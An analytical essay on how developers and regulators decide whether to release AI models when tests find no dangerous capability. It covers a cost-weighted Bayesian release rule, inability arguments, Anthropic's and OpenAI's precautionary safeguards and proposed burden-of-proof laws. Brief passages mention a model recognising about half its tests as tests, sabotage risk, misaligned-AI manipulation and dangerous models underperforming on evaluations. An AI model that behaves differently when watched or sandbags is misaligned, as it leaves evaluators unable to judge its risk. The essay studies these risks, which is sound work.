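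The median respondent to the 2025 survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI raised all three. The squared errors of these forecasts, where lower is better, are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Leaving out the third question would have made the respondents look well informed. Three questions are too few to judge anyone, and a fourth, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category. If forecasts that are turning out wrong are dropped more or less often than those turning out right, the score for the rest is biased.

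*hurtling through 2026* (2026) follows a better design. Its author chose five areas, including video, game design and mathematics, and named two tasks in each: one that the author thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. The author reviewed all ten in August, so readers could see the failures as well as the successes. Because the harder tasks were on the list from the start, the absence of those capabilities at the end of the year would count in the forecaster's favour.

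Forecasting errors can also look one-sided because of the questions people ask. Benchmarks are easy to score, so they dominate question sets, and forecasters have lately been too cautious about them. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a case that is harder to score, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Its assumptions about growth in computing power held up well, but its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. Whether the report counts as a success therefore depends on whether the scorer asks about the assumptions or only the date.

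## What should be decided when no dangerous capability has been found?

A developer whose tests find nothing still has to decide whether to release the model. The decision depends on how probable danger remains, but also on what a mistake would cost. Kaur combines the two in one rule. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. If a needless delay costs 1, the expected cost of releasing is L × P(danger), and the expected cost of waiting is P(safe). Releasing costs no more than waiting when:

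P(danger) / P(safe) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the odds of danger after the test, which equal the prior odds O multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. A null result therefore justifies release if:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O)

Suppose a developer gives AdvBench's 520 harmful requests to two models, one for writing advertisements and one for biology research, and neither gives a harmful answer. Before the test, she thought each model was equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or an acceptable rate of 0.5%. The result lowers the probability of the 1% rate to about 7% for both models. If L is 10 for the advertising model, she can accept a probability of up to 9%, so she should release it. If L is 100 for the biology model, she can accept a probability of at most 1%, so she should hold it back.

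The table shows how many clean requests she would need at even prior odds, if the acceptable rate is always half the elevated one.

| L | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Elevated rate of 1% | Elevated rate of 0.1% | Elevated rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 1% | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

The number of requests needed rises by a fixed amount if a wrong release is ten times as bad, but it is multiplied by ten if the harm is ten times rarer. When L is 100, 915 requests are easy to run, but the 92,097 needed for a rate of 0.01% are close to the 100,000 that Kaur takes as a practical limit.

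The number of clean requests needed also depends on the prior. If the developer had started with a 10% probability that the biology model had the elevated rate of 1%, 478 clean requests would have been enough, and AdvBench would have been large enough to supply them. Nobody can measure L or O precisely, and people with different interests will choose different values. A company bears much of the loss from a delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a dangerous model, so a company's L is probably lower than the public's.

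Kaur's rule leaves out a common choice, releasing the model with extra safeguards. Suppose the loss from adding safeguards is a fifth of the loss from a needless delay, and safeguards prevent 95% of the harm. For the biology model, which has a 7% probability of being dangerous, the expected loss is then about 6.8 for a plain release, 0.93 for waiting and 0.54 for a release with safeguards. With these invented figures, safeguards have the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of danger is between about 0.2% and 13%.

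### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using an AI system in a particular setting is acceptable. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even if it were inclined to. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes such an argument for an AI that might manipulate a company's employees. Testers first try to bring out the model's best performance. The developer can make the argument if the model still fails consistently or lacks skills that manipulation requires, such as strategic planning.

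Anthropic made a judgement of this kind in early 2025 about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model would cross the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic relied partly on proxy tasks, which stand in for work that would be too dangerous to test directly. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model showed some improvement on these tasks but was "sufficiently far below" the threshold to be released under the company's ordinary protections.

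The reasoning depends on three assumptions. The dangerous work must require the skills that the proxy tasks measure, or else failing those tasks proves little. The testers must have gotten the model to perform close to its best. And the safety margin between the model's measured ability and the threshold must be wide enough to cover any ability the testers missed and any improvement before the next test.

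Anthropic has had trouble with the last two. In an October 2024 review, included in its public log of safety policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning. The policy had called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" as a margin, but in one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish one, and its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and judged the risk to be minimal. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, so the margin had to cover twice as much time.

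*Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. A null result alone was therefore not enough to release a model under ordinary protections.

### Safeguards for a danger nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make the inability argument for its next model, Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Neither finding established that a novice could build a weapon with its help. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed stricter protections, but could not rule out that it did. It therefore released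 Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included tighter security against theft of the model and software that blocks certain answers about weapons.

Anthropic had decided after the previous launch to prepare these protections early, so it could improve them before they were needed. It continued to test Opus 4 and kept the option of removing them.

OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests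 and sending some to experts for review. OpenAI gave the same reason for its precautions with GPT-5.

Both companies released their models, but they changed the conditions of release because they were uncertain about the danger. This makes sense if safeguards cost much less than a long delay. Anthropic (2026) later reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

The stakes were higher with OpenAI's Astra in August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra. It paused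 any internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that testers later told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. One difficulty was that Astra recognised about half the tests as tests. The August decision was about what Astra could do, but the testers were unsure how it would behave, and safeguards against human hackers do not resolve that doubt.

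### What the companies' policies require now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because many results had become ambiguous. It explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

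The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the capability thresholds are now among the industry recommendations. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including their abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the safeguards in place.

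This allows for cases where an inability argument is too weak on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The weakness of the new approach is that a company can fully describe a risk without having committed in advance to a response.

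OpenAI has kept its thresholds, and in May 2026 it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). However, Luisa Rodriguez points out that a 2025 revision allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This has some logic, because holding back a model prevents less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

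### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Suppose a court blocks a model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. That threshold is right if a wrong release does as much harm as a needless delay. If a wrong release does 100 times as much harm, the court should block a model when the probability of danger is above about 1%. Under the original threshold, it would allow models with a probability between 1% and 50%, even though blocking them would reduce expected harm. If the developer instead had to show a 99% probability of safety, the court would delay those models.

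Anthropic's draft for a US law, which Politico reported on 16 October 2026, puts most of the burden on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models and have outsiders evaluate them, but the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. The catastrophe would have to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. To block the model, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge.

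Anthropic's proposals from June had been less demanding. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the power to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring that the harm be imminent. The rival FRONTIER Act does require an "imminent catastrophic risk", but WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the act would let the commerce secretary suspend development.

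In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the department would also have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but sees a possible reason to limit emergency powers, since a president could abuse them against a company he dislikes.

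Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, also cites the danger that a power to stop models could be abused. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the power is never used. Mowshowitz replies that some mistakes with AI cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the government's only source of information from inside the company may be evaluators the company chose. If so, the government's lack of evidence of danger would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

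The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government would therefore have to base its case on a forecast. A judge would be wrong to treat this record as strong evidence of safety if the model had abilities that earlier ones lacked.

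On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They would shift more of the burden to developers. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could stop training or deployment if a model reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety standard for that level.

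Under that last principle, the government would need to show only that the model was capable enough to require certain protections and did not have them, not that a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei also proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help improve its successor. The wait would give researchers time to look for problems, and it would apply even if nobody had found any.

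Critics doubt that these rules would be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that a company could satisfy the reporting rules on paper and that the required tests might have no consequences. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban amounts to setting L so high that no null result could justify release.

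### Can a developer ever rule out a danger?

No developer can prove that a model has no dangerous ability, because another prompt or tool might still reveal one. A regulator who demanded such proof would in effect ban the model. Even a less absolute standard can be impractical. Kaur calculates that, with L at 100 and even prior odds, a developer would need 921,028 clean requests for an elevated harm rate of 0.001%, more than nine times the practical limit.

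But a developer can meet a standard that specifies a rate, a margin and an acceptable risk of error. For a harm rate of 1%, the same calculation requires only 915 requests. Companies have also been willing to rule out some dangers in some models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, did not approach the thresholds that worried it, and OpenAI classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity rather than Critical. Both companies were judging their own products and may have been wrong.

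Outsiders can check such a judgement only if the standard is public. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complains that Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4 without having publicly defined ASL-4. The complaint is fair about the protections, but two months earlier Anthropic had described some of the abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, including substantial help for a state's weapons programme. Kaur proposes that developers publish the values of L and O behind each decision. They should also say when a harm is too rare for any feasible number of clean requests to justify release.

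For rare harms, better tests can justify release when more requests cannot. If an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, three independent failed attacks are enough to justify release at even odds with L at 100. This works only if the failures are independent. If there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model would underperform on all the tests, the likelihood ratio is at least 0.01, and at even odds no number of these tests could justify release with L above 100. The developer would then need a different kind of evidence, or safeguards that reduce the harm from a mistaken release.
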